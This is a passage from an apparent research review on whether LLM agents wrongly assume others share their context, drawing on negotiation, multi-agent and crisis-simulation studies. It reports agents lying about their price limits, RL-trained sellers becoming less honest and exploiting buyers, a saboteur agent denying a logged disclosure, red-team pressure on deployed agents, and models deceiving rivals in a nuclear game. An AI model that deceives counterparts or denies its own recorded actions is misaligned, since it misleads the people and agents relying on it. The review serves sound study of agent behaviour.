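The two easiest puzzles were Grid Coordination, where an agent would be right to assume that its partner sees what it sees, and Scene Comparison, where an agent can tell from the goal that the views differ. The two hardest were those in which one agent has to describe something its partner can't see. A false assumption of a shared view would produce this pattern, but so would GPT-4o being bad at describing abstract shapes and reading maps, and the puzzles differ in too many other ways to choose between these explanations.

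Hernandez and Wilson had GPT-4o itself list the errors in every conversation, including the successful ones. They grouped the 1,621 errors by similarity into six patterns. Two concern perception (how the agents read images and handled space), two concern adaptation (whether they tracked progress and used feedback), and two concern coordination (failures to verify and failures of grounding, which is establishing that both sides have understood the same thing). Failure to use feedback was a particularly strong sign that a conversation would end badly, with agents repeating the same unsuccessful approach.

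The researchers then added one instruction for each pattern to both agents' prompts and ran 200 more conversations. Success rose to 70.5%. That is a real improvement for a few lines of text, but because all six instructions were added together, it is unclear whether the one on grounding helped.

The evidence for the claim about compliance is limited. The comparison with people covers one model from 2024 and relies on earlier research on related tasks, because the study had no human participants. The claim also seems hard to reconcile with the agents' failure to use feedback, and with CooperBench, where agents ignored what their partners told them. Perhaps agents agree in words but don't change what they do. In the exchange about the data type, as Stanford's article describes it, the second agent acknowledged the warning and proceeded anyway.

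Compliance and egocentrism can also occur together, since egocentric bias affects what a speaker leaves out and compliance affects how a listener replies. The HiddenBench agent that wrote "I agree—let's choose East Town" was being compliant, and it may also have been withholding a fact it assumed the others knew. PARLEY lists the errors in a conversation, but the "likely cause" it gives is GPT-4o's guess, so the study doesn't establish whether a vague description came from a mistaken belief about the partner's view or from poor visual perception.

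*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closer to a design that could test for this error. In the study, people worked with GPT-4.1 by chat to solve a puzzle, under conditions that differed in situation awareness, or how well the partners could follow the state of the task. In the human research behind the puzzle, situation awareness depends largely on whether the partners share a view of the workspace. When experimenters reduced that view, people compensated by describing things in more detail, confirming more often and asking for more clarification. A speaker that assumed its view was shared would have no reason to do this, so comparing the model's messages with and without a shared view would test for the error fairly directly.

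Poelitz and colleagues report that the puzzle reproduced established findings from pairs of people, but that results diverged clearly when one partner was an AI. They caution against relying on polite signs of understanding, because a model can seem to share its partner's meaning just by repeating their words. The benchmark therefore also measures whether the pair coordinates successfully. This measure can miss the omissions that concern us here, because a person who notices a gap can ask about it, and the pair may then succeed anyway.

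The human studies that Poelitz and colleagues review suggest another innocent reason for leaving things out. Speakers often start with a short description and rely on the listener to ask for more, because this takes less effort overall than composing a perfect message. A could reasonably send B a brief note, or even nothing, and wait for a question, but this works only if B asks. Earlier analyses that they cite found that people and models differ in how often they seek clarification. Models that learned to be brief from human conversation, but didn't learn to ask, would leave many omissions uncorrected even if they judged each other's knowledge perfectly.

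## Negotiations with private information

Withholding a relevant fact is usually a mistake in a cooperative task, but it may be part of an agent's job in a negotiation. Suppose that agents A and B, the buyer and the supplier from the payment example, are now negotiating next year's contract. A shouldn't tell B the highest price it would pay, and it may prefer not to mention that its payment system has been failing. Silence is therefore even weaker evidence here than in HiddenBench that an agent wrongly assumes the other side can see what it sees. A more useful test is whether agents act as if the other side can't see everything they can.

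### One writer or two agents

Researchers have often simulated conversations by having one model write both sides. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared this method with separate agents, using 90 scenarios in which two characters have private goals. In one, somebody is selling an antique chair for $100 and the other character wants it for $80. There were three versions:

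- One model knows both goals and writes the whole dialogue.
- Two agents each play one character and see only that character's goal and secrets.
- Two agents each play one character but can read the other's goal and secrets.

GPT-4 then scored out of ten how well the characters had achieved their goals.

| Model | Two agents with private goals | Two agents who can read each other's goals | One model writing both sides |
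|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 |

Letting the agents read each other's goals closed about nine-tenths of the gap for Mixtral but only a third of it for GPT-3.5. The rest of GPT-3.5's gap must have another source, probably that a single writer controls both characters and can make them agree. When the characters bargained over second-hand goods, the single writer closed a deal in 94% of conversations and the separate agents in 30%. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a friend in common. On average, a character named the right friend 13% of the way through the single writer's conversations and 39% of the way through the separate agents'. In one script, a character asks almost immediately about Jacob, the only name on both lists, though the character couldn't have known that the other list included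 him.

The study also bears on the argument that models pick up bad habits from text by authors who know all sides. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 further on 1,252 of these scripts, then had it play a single character. Its turns became shorter and more natural, and it now closed 93% of the bargaining deals, probably because it had become more agreeable. When looking for a mutual friend, it copied the scripts' habit of suggesting one name early on, without the knowledge that made the habit work. In one conversation it tried Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom the other character knew. Asking a stranger about Chris is reasonable, so this is only mild evidence that all-knowing authors teach models to act on knowledge they lack. The paper's text reports that the training helped with bargaining and barely helped with finding friends, but the scores in its appendix suggest the opposite.

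The earlier result on deals is now mostly of historical interest. In the four 2026 studies discussed below, separate agents reached agreement in at least 78% of negotiations under every main condition, and usually in more than 95%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier result, because both sides can always gain from a deal in the newer experiments, and some of the prompts urge agents to reach one.

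### Fluent talks, poor deals

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind HiddenBench, audited 160 negotiations between agents from two unnamed model families. Each of the 40 scenarios was a job offer or a supplier contract with five issues, and each issue had five possible outcomes. Each side had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. Two of the issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so both could gain by trading. On a third, one side's gain was the other's loss, and a fourth hardly mattered to either side. On the fifth, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice that they agreed.

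The researchers ran each scenario four times, once for each combination of seating and prompt. The model families swapped seats, and the prompt either told the agents to be truthful about their priorities or allowed them to misrepresent them. Because the researchers had both sides' tables, they could check all 3,125 possible packages and identify the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off.

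The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average, but the deals were poor. Only one of the 154 deals (0.7%) was on the frontier. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value, and 76.6% of deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing.

The best of thousands of possible packages is hard to find, so it helps to compare the agents' results with chance. A package drawn at random from those both sides would accept loses 24.1% of the joint value, slightly more than the agents lost. On the issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, the agents did no better than chance, choosing that outcome 23.4% of the time compared with 24.8% for random packages.

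Deception doesn't explain much of this. Agents that had to be truthful lost 19.5% of the value and agents that could mislead lost 21.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. An illusion of transparency could explain some of it, because an agent that thinks its wishes are obvious has little reason to state them. But the audit doesn't report how often agents stated what they wanted on the shared issue, so we can't tell whether silence was the problem. People also miss such issues, because they tend to assume the other side's interests are opposed to their own.

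### Projecting wants and projecting knowledge

To find out what the agents had understood, the researchers ran 2,880 probes on the frozen transcripts, nine for each agent in each negotiation. In most probes, a model read the transcript together with a private points table and reported what the partner seemed to care about. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and misjudged the partner's walk-away point by 22.9 points out of 100. A model reading the transcript as an outsider did just as well as one reading it as the negotiator, at 53.8%.

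The most informative probes gave an outsider the same transcript twice and changed only the outsider's own points table. The outsider identified the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time when its table matched the partner's and 51.6% of the time when its table opposed the partner's. The 15-point gap therefore came from the outsider's own stake. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior did not change it.

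The reader partly filled in the partner's preferences with its own, so it looked perceptive when the two matched. Almost all of the gap came from the matching table, which raised accuracy by 12.8 points over the ordinary one, while the opposed table lowered it by only 2.2. The ordinary table was probably already misleading, because the two sides always had different top priorities, which would explain why the opposed table lowered accuracy so little.

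Projecting preferences is a different error from projecting information. Suppose A cares most about fast delivery. If A projects its preferences, it thinks B also cares most about fast delivery. If A projects its information, it thinks B knows how much A cares about it. Either error can occur without the other, and reminding A that B has never seen its instructions would help only with the second. The swapped-tables test can't detect the second error, because the outsider isn't negotiating with anyone who might know its stake.

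Another probe asked each agent what its partner believed the agent's top priority to be. The agents named their true top priority 68.8% of the time, although their partners had it right only 51.2% of the time. This resembles the finding by Van Boven and colleagues that human negotiators overestimated how well their partners could read their preferences. If we treat the two percentages as probabilities, Madarász's formula gives $a \approx 0.36$, somewhat below the human figures.

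I would put little weight on that number if it were the only evidence, and the audit gives several reasons for doubt.

Each probe asked for a single guess, which can overstate a moderate belief, as it could in Decrypto. The agents' answers also matched what the partner reported in 72.5% of cases, and the difference between 72.5% and 68.8% is too small to show which of the two the agents were tracking. Li and colleagues think both sides' answers came from the shared conversation. One model also answered for both seats, so some of the agreement may come from that model interpreting the same transcript the same way twice. In nearly a third of cases, the agent named something other than its real priority, which an agent that simply treated its context as shared wouldn't do.

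The audit is less convincing on whether projection spoils deals. Readers spotted the issue on which both sides wanted the same thing about as often with a matching table (34.1%) as with an opposed one (35.3%). The half of the negotiations in which the agents had read each other better lost 20.0% of the value, and the other half lost 21.3%.

### Knowing more and getting less

In two 2026 studies, telling agents what the other side wanted often made them bargain worse. It should have helped if they bargain badly because they misread the other side.

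In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had copies of the same model haggle over groceries. Each side had a limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. If the buyer's limit is $2 and the seller's is $1, any price in between benefits both, and the $1 gap is the surplus they divide. For up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The prompt gave each agent either the other side's exact limit or only a range. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus, in percent.

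| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 29 | 68 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 28 | 64 | 44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 33 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 41 | 67 | 50 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 | 42 | 64 | 43 |

With all five models, the uninformed side took more of the surplus, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side takes most of it. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit scored 15 to 19 points lower than when neither side knew the other's limit.

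Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side drifts towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening price, though they didn't test this explanation. In one game where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller of bread opened at $3.20 to a buyer who could pay at most $2.64. A seller who knew that limit would have no reason to ask for more, so it would start lower and probably finish lower.

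The results in the table don't fit an illusion of transparency well. A seller that acted as if the buyer could see its limit should do about as well as when both limits are known. Four of the five models did clearly worse than that when only the seller knew. Qwen's sellers fit the pattern, with 42% against 43%, but its informed buyers didn't.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports negotiations in which agents agreed the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, model, warranty and delivery date. Informed agents received a list of what the other side considered critical, important or flexible, with advice on using it as leverage. A score of 0 meant a deal no better than walking away, and 1 meant the agent's ideal deal. Giving Qwen3-235B the list only when it played the seller raised the buyer's score from 0.65 to 0.72 and lowered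 the seller's from 0.45 to 0.40. The pattern was the same with DeepSeek-R1, though the seller's loss was within the noise.

The size of the buyer's gain is doubtful for Qwen, because the scores seem to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal, and informing the seller raised the failure rate from 13% to 22%. If we count each failure as zero, the buyer's average stays at about 0.56 and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The information didn't help the seller under either way of scoring.

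The agents had understood the list. In their reasoning, they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. The trouble came when they revised their offers, which Cosentino and colleagues measured with two quantities. The concession in a new offer is

$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\; d_f \Delta_f),$$

where $d_f$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which way the agent thinks the other side wants term $f$ to move, and $\Delta_f$ is how far the agent's offer moved. The agent's own gain is

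$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k,$$

taken over the $K$ terms that matter most to the agent, with weights $\theta_k$. A seller that adds annual service for a buyer who wants it, and raises the price in return, has a positive $c$ and a positive $g$. In the experiment, $g$ was usually close to zero or negative on turns where the agent made a concession. When only one side had the list, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

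Final prices depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers also had each agent write down something to give and something to demand before every offer. The offers were tidier, but the deals were no better, and the failure rate among informed Qwen agents rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, the buyer conceded on the down payment to get $7,000 for its old car, and the seller offered accessories if the trade-in price went back to $5,000.

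In earlier tests, some models could say what somebody knew but then acted as if they couldn't. These agents did something similar with what somebody wanted. For the payment example, this suggests that giving A an accurate account of B's position may not be enough to change how A treats B.

### Bluffing on purpose

Agents bluff about their limits, which they would have no reason to do if they treated their context as shared. In the grocery experiment, GPT-5.2 rated agents' honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie about the limit, 1 is a misleading claim, and 2 means keeping quiet without misleading. When only one side knew both limits, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model. In the bread game, where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30 when its limit was $1.32. In its private notes for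 the opening round, it planned to start high as an anchor and then concede slowly. In the car negotiations, an informed buyer described terms the seller cared little about as "areas I can push on" in its reasoning.

This is evidence against a general failure to notice that the other side lacks information. It is weaker evidence than it might be, because the informed seller didn't have to notice this itself. It learned from its prompt that the buyer didn't know its exact limit, and what range the buyer had in mind. Ackerman's game similarly became much easier when the models were given a list of who knows what.

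The study also can't show why sellers bluff, because GPT-5.2 didn't rate the negotiations in which both sides knew both limits. If sellers made the same claims to buyers who could see that they were false, they would just be talking the way sellers talk in their training data. If the claims stopped, the sellers would be taking account of what the buyer knew. In the notation from the payment example, the study measures a bluffing equivalent of $e_0$ but has no second rate to compare it with.

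Training for profit made agents more aggressive. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used two reinforcement learning methods to train the small model Qwen3-8B as a seller, rewarding it for its share of the surplus. Prices rose by 35% to 47% of the surplus when only the seller was informed, and the honesty rating fell by 0.4 to 0.7 points. One of the trained sellers sold at an average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, its messages stayed as bland as before and only the prices changed. Such an agent exploits its counterpart, but perhaps without tracking what the counterpart knows any more closely.

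### Inferring a hidden type

A seller often has to work out what kind of customer it has. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a payment. The buyer knows whether demand for its product is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Each unit costs the seller 30 to make and sells to consumers for 60. If demand is normally distributed, the best possible contract creates a joint profit of about 2,160 when demand is high and about 960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand therefore has good reason to act as if demand were low.

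In the theoretical benchmark, rational players overcome much of the problem of private information through timing. When the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer accepts it at once, whereas a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer. The seller can therefore infer the buyer's type from a refusal. Averaged over who makes the first offer, high-demand buyers settle in 1.00 rounds and low-demand buyers in 1.51.

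The models' buyers took 2.88 and 3.08 rounds. The order is right, but the gap is small for negotiations this long, so a seller could learn little from the timing. The agents still agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available profit before accounting for the cost of delay. The weakest model from each provider accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, a more basic failure than poor inference. For the stronger models the rate was 0.6% or less.

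These totals don't show whether buyers hid their type on purpose, but one result hints that some revealed it by accident. When the researchers removed free text and let agents exchange only numbers, GPT-5-mini buyers raised their share of the profit from 41.9% to 51.3%, as we would expect if they had been giving away their strong demand in conversation. But with Google's two stronger models, the same change favoured sellers, so talking doesn't generally hurt the side with private information. The prompts again explained the rules of the game, including the seller's uncertainty about the buyer. No agent in these bargaining experiments had to discover for itself that the other side was missing something, which is what A failed to do.

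### Letting a secret slip

Negotiators keep secrets from a rival, but in many jobs an agent has to share some facts and protect others in the same conversation. The agents in *SOTOPIA-TOM*, which have sharing policies and can send direct messages, face this problem. Such an agent can fail by withholding what a partner needs or by broadcasting something that only one partner should receive.

The second kind of failure looks like the opposite of an illusion of transparency, but the two can share a cause. An agent that acts as if B already knows about the fault has no reason to announce it or to avoid mentioning it. If the conversation turned to payment dates, it might write, "Given last week's fault, could we pay on the 15th?" Operators who had told it to keep the fault quiet would see a leak caused by the agent's assumption that B already knew. Accidental disclosure has a simpler cause. The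 fault report is in the window, and some of it ends up in the message. Zhang's open-weight models disclosed speech this way even though they could correctly identify it as something their character hadn't heard.

A's wording can suggest why it leaked the fault. It may have assumed that B already knew if it mentions the fault in passing, whereas reporting it as news ("our payment system had a fault last week") fits accidental disclosure. A better test would keep the sharing policy fixed and state in A's window that B hasn't heard about the fault. This should make leaks from assumed knowledge rarer but leave the rate of accidental ones about the same.

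For the same reason, having an agent write down what each of the others knows before it sends anything should help with leaks that come from assumed knowledge. It could help less with accidental disclosure, because the secret can also appear in the notes, as it did in the lists that some of Zhang's models wrote. The audit suggests a variation for negotiators, in which an agent commits to a guess about its partner before it sees its own points table. The audit doesn't test this variation, which would be difficult to use in practice because a working agent normally has its own instructions in the window before it meets anybody.

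## Observations of running agent systems

The agents in these games and negotiations met for a limited number of rounds, and researchers decided what each could see. When agents run for days on real software, it is less clear who can see what. One agent may post in a public chat, send email, keep a memory file and save documents online, each with different readers. It also usually starts a new conversation without most of the previous one. Nobody in these systems varies what another agent knows while holding everything else fixed, so observers can establish that an error happens but seldom why.

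### Mistakes about who is reading

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with memory files, email and access to the chat service Discord, and twenty researchers tried for two weeks to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, with Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the underlying model. The aim was to find out which failures can happen, so the study does not report failure rates.

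One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret. Ash said it would "reply silently via email only", but it posted this in a public Discord channel, which revealed that there was a secret. This is the reverse of an illusion of transparency, because Ash treated a public message as private. Shapira and colleagues' explanation, that the agents "did not reliably track which channels were visible to whom", would cover errors in either direction.

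Ash's mistake may have come as much from its software, OpenClaw, as from the model. OpenClaw wakes each agent every half hour and delivers whatever it writes, unless the reply is a fixed phrase meaning nothing needs attention. If ordinary chat works the same way, anything Ash wrote in answer to a Discord message went to Discord, including a promise to stay silent there. Ash would then have been wrong about where its text was going, a narrower mistake than misjudging what people know.

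A similar confusion occurred in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers pursue shared goals using a group chat, email and Google Docs. It began with four agents and now has 27, which work eight hours a day. Kozobarich describes the project as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. She doesn't date the episodes, but this one involved Claude Opus 4.6, so it took place in 2026.

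The agents were building a game together, and each day some of them secretly drew the role of saboteur. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it was a saboteur in a routine progress update to the group chat. When Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, Sonnet denied it, even after Opus 4.6 produced timestamped logs. It insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat: "Internal memory ≠ chat messages." Some agents couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

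Sonnet may have mentioned its role because the role was in its context window, just as Zhang's models repeated speech their characters couldn't hear. Its denial could have been a lie, since deceiving the others was its job that day, or an honest error. Village agents save what they consider important after every 40 actions, and each new session starts from that memory file and the recent chats. If Sonnet's role was still in its window but the message mentioning it was not, the obvious conclusion would have been that the others had read its memory. Seeing what the window contained when Sonnet issued the denial would help determine whether it was lying or mistaken.

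### Knowledge that stays behind

The agent Ash had become suspicious of a researcher in a Discord channel and was refusing their requests. When the same person contacted it through a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own warnings, and it trusted them. The absence of that text from its context window explains the change without a theory of how models represent other minds. A person outside the system is likely to assume that an agent knows in one channel what it learned in another.

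OpenClaw creates some of these gaps on purpose. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of its documentation, the software loads an agent's long-term memory file in private sessions and "never in group contexts". Agents also keep daily notes, but they seem to read them only because they are instructed to, and the researchers found memory across sessions fairly unreliable.

This adds another possible reason for agent A's silence about the payment fault. Suppose A learns of the fault in a private session with its owner and saves it to its long-term memory file. Later, B asks about the invoice in a group chat, where the software doesn't load that file. A doesn't mention the fault because it doesn't know about it in that session. Someone who read A's memory file would find the fault there and might wrongly conclude that A had chosen to keep quiet or had assumed that B knew.

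In another episode, Ash had published a researcher's name without permission. After a complaint, it removed the name from its memory files and said "the record is gone". The conversation was still in its context window, however, and in a private chat Ash told a second researcher that it knew the first. Ash correctly explained the difference between its stored memory and its current context, but by then the explanation looked like evasion. As with the missed payment, a statement that made sense from inside the agent's system looked dishonest to someone who couldn't see that system. The researcher who complained was deliberately putting pressure on Ash, so we can't tell how an ordinary user would have reacted.

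Agents in the Village misread people and one another in a similar way. They once spent a day searching for a document that had never existed. When humans told them so, the agents interpreted the correction as gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search, and they treated this as evidence that the document had existed.

The episode closest to the missed payment happened during the sabotage game. Claude Code, one of the agents, had a technical failure, and the others voted it out. The next day an administrator confirmed that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let the vote stand, and one of them later wrote in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

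Here one agent had a real software fault, and the others took it for bad faith. The wording of the memory suggests that Claude Code did explain itself, so silence probably wasn't the problem. The game also gave everyone a reason to expect deception. At another point, DeepSeek's model mistakenly found a hidden message in GPT-5's badly indented code, and the group voted GPT-5 out too. Behavior in such a game is weak evidence of how suppliers' agents would treat a late payment. The note in memory is more worrying, because an agent that reads it in a fresh window will start with the accusation and without the administrator's correction.

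### Assuming the other side has the same things

Doug and Mira, two Claude agents with the same owner, provide the most direct example of something like projection. A researcher prompted Doug to teach Mira how to download research papers, which Doug had learned to do with human help. Doug sent instructions, including a download command, but Mira's machine had no browser and the site blocked the download. Mira reported exactly what had failed. Doug described what was installed on its own machine and suggested an alternative address, which worked.

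In Shapira and colleagues' interpretation, Doug began by implicitly assuming that Mira's setup matched its own. That would have been a sensible guess, since the two agents had the same owner and ran on the same framework, and Doug couldn't inspect Mira's machine. The mistake wasted only one round of messages because Mira said what had gone wrong.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors on a much larger scale, in more than 2,500 runs with recent models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in its own container with private files, acted for its own person or organisation, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers sorted the failures into 20 kinds. In one kind, which they call a misdirected request, an agent asks another to analyse material that only the asker holds.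 One agent that received such a request replied that it didn't have the contract and that the files were "probably on your machine". Others carried out the request without mentioning that they had never seen the files.

An agent that thought everyone could see its files would make this kind of request, but in one published transcript the asker introduced its summary of a confidential memo with "Background you need", so it evidently didn't think the specialist had read the memo. It may have chosen the specialist for its job title without knowing which documents the specialist held. The replies are also evidence against a general illusion of transparency. One agent began its answer by listing what it had and what it lacked, so that the reader wouldn't rely on the answer too much.

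In other cases, lead agents that had a directory of their colleagues often contacted none of them. Whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the task named the documents their colleagues held. Some assumed their own context was complete and wrote that documents were "not provided" when a colleague they had never contacted had them.

The reasons agents gave for not writing to anyone fit two of the other explanations for A's silence, relevance and confidentiality. One Claude agent wrote that the others had "no role in this deliverable", and another saw no reason to send privileged work to colleagues who hadn't asked for it. Agents running on OpenAI's Codex software sent no messages in 46 runs, and the lead agent never mentioned the other agents in any of them. An agent that never considers its colleagues isn't making a mistake about what they know. This may be the best description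 of A, which dealt with a fault in its own payment system and had no instruction to think about B.

One of the customer-service runs contains an omission much like A's. A coordinator asked a legal specialist whether a discount had been approved and learned that it had, with a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap on renewal increases. The coordinator never told the agent responsible for the customer's record, and the final record lacked those terms. The coordinator may have assumed that the other agent could look up the approval, or it may have lost track of the task. The published excerpt doesn't show which.

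Plain software faults can produce the same result. In a legal task, the specialist who held the key expert report was still waiting for a colleague when the lead agent filed its memorandum. The specialist then tried to send the lead its analysis, but the message channel closed before it got through, and the specialist saved the work to its own folder. A wrong sharing permission would be just as misleading. If agent A saved an explanation in a shared folder but set the permissions so that agent B couldn't open it, B would still receive no explanation. The folder's access log would show the problem, but the two agents' messages might not.

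The Village's agents also write guides for newcomers but don't point newcomers to them, and later agents rediscover the same lessons. According to Kozobarich, the agents don't return to their own records either, so it seems more likely that they write documents out of habit than that they assume others have read any file they can open.

It isn't clear how B would respond if A did explain the fault. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another's factual claim, so B might accept the explanation. But the Village's saboteur hunters rejected an explanation even after an administrator had confirmed it, probably because the game had warned them that somebody was lying.

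### How often agents withhold information

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), the best-known count of these failures, Cemri, Pan and colleagues defined 14 kinds and had a language model label 1,642 records of agent teams at work. Withheld information made up less than 1% of the failures. Failing to ask for clarification was eight times as common, at 6.8%. Losing the conversation history accounted for 2.8% and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%.

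In one example, a Phone Agent didn't tell its Supervisor what kind of username a login required, and the Supervisor didn't ask. Cemri and colleagues connect such failures with theory of mind, because the agents didn't work out what others needed to know. They also warn that similar symptoms can have different causes, which could be true of the Phone Agent's silence.

Two counts from October 2026 look quite different. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has a category for relevant information that one agent holds but doesn't clearly communicate. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the labels of Cemri and colleagues to three small open-weight models on a mix of tasks that includes HiddenBench.

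| Source | Withheld or poorly shared information | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 0.85% | all failures labelled |
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | 6.4% (29 of 456) | records with a failure of communication or deliberation |
| *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* | 18.5% | all conversations, before training |

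These figures are shares of different things, so they don't show that the problem grew. For example, if each of Cemri and colleagues' records contained five labelled failures, 0.85% of failures would be about 4% of records. The difference in tasks matters even more. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that earlier failure studies assumed one coordinator, a shared workspace or a single owner, and an agent has little to withhold if its teammates can read most of what it reads. HiddenBench gives every agent a fact that its teammates can't see.

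The labels are also uncertain. A missing question is often visible in a transcript, since the agent carries on with an unclear instruction. Withheld information is harder to spot because the labeller has to notice that a fact in an agent's record is missing from its messages, so the low figure from 2025 may be partly an undercount. That study's models are also old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

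In the training experiment, the small models ignored their teammates' input less often after training and were less likely to proceed without clarification, but the share of conversations with withheld information was practically unchanged at 18.7%. So agents can get better at listening and asking without getting better at volunteering what they know. In the payment example, B would ask about the missing money before suspending deliveries, but A would still wait for the question before sharing what it knows.

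None of these counts has a category for falsely assuming that the other side already knows something, so such cases would be classified as withheld information.

### Warnings from developers

Anthropic warns engineers not to assume that an agent shares their context, which suggests that people make this mistake often enough for the company to write about it. The warning doesn't show how often the mistake happens, since guidance of this kind doesn't count the instructions that worked. It is also only indirect evidence about what agents assume, because it concerns people's assumptions about agents.

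A warning to the agents themselves would be more relevant, for example that a sub-agent hasn't seen the conversation or that a user can't see tool outputs. But even that might not be a response to a model's mistake. A developer who gives every sub-agent a fresh context window has to document that anyway, just as OpenClaw's documentation explains which files an agent sees in a group chat.

Such warnings also make running systems harder to interpret. If A's operator adds the line "suppliers can't see your tool outputs" and A then tells B about the fault, we don't learn whether A would have realized without the line that B couldn't see them. The same is true of the bargaining agents whose prompts stated what the other side didn't know. To find out, a researcher would have to delete the line and compare A's messages with and without it.

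## Crisis simulations and the evidence on escalation

Researchers have more control in simulations than in live systems, because they decide what each side knows and can read both sides' private reasoning. Several groups have simulated international crises, where misreading a rival would do far more harm than a suspended delivery.

The claim that an illusion of transparency makes agents escalate requires two steps. In the payment example, A first keeps quiet about the software fault because the reason for its pause seems evident. A then reads B's suspension of deliveries as the act of a supplier that knew about the fault, which in the earlier calculation put A's suspicion at 0.67 instead of 0.25. Either step can happen without the other, since A may stay silent for some other reason and still interpret B fairly. B's mistake of taking an unexplained pause for bad faith isn't part of the claim,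 because B lacks a fact but doesn't overestimate what anyone else knows.

No experiment so far seems to show both links in the same run. The one that comes closest is a simulated nuclear crisis.

### A nuclear crisis between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

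On every turn, each model first assesses the situation, including how far its rival has kept its word, and forecasts the rival's next move. It then chooses a signal, which is what it publicly declares it will do, and an action, which is what it does and may differ from the signal. Both models go through these steps at the same time, and each reads the other's signal only afterwards, along with the action.

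The 30 actions form a ladder from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only descriptions. The side that takes the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points wins the game.

Each leader sees a profile of itself, the military balance, an intelligence assessment of its rival, and the rival's signals and actions over the last five turns. Cases where the rival went far beyond its signal remain visible for longer. Neither leader sees the other's assessments, forecasts or private reasons.

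The table shows how closely each model's actions followed its signals and how well it predicted its rivals' actions. A positive number in the last column means that rivals acted more aggressively than the model predicted.

| Model | Actions that matched the signal | Average action minus signal | Average forecast error | Rival's average action minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | +27 | 85 | −6 |
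| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | +14 | 149 | −55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | −8 | 97 | +43 |

Payne counts a signal and an action as matching if they are within 50 points of each other. That is generous near the middle of the ladder, where a leader who signalled a full-scale conventional assault (80) and then announced that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125) would count as consistent.

GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint from rivals than they showed, and Gemini expected more aggression. Any of the models could be badly wrong, and when they underestimated a rival, they missed by 135 to 179 points on average. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to strike Claude's cities and won.

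Payne describes one kind of misreading as projection. Claude often went further than it had signalled, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-calibration when it was deliberate. In Payne's view, GPT-5.2 valued consistency and couldn't imagine a rival that didn't. Even if he is right, GPT-5.2 was projecting its way of reasoning rather than its private information, much as the negotiators described earlier projected their preferences. The passage he quotes also allows that Claude "cannot reliably control" its own escalation, which was sometimes true, as the next part of the design shows.

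### Did trust make things worse?

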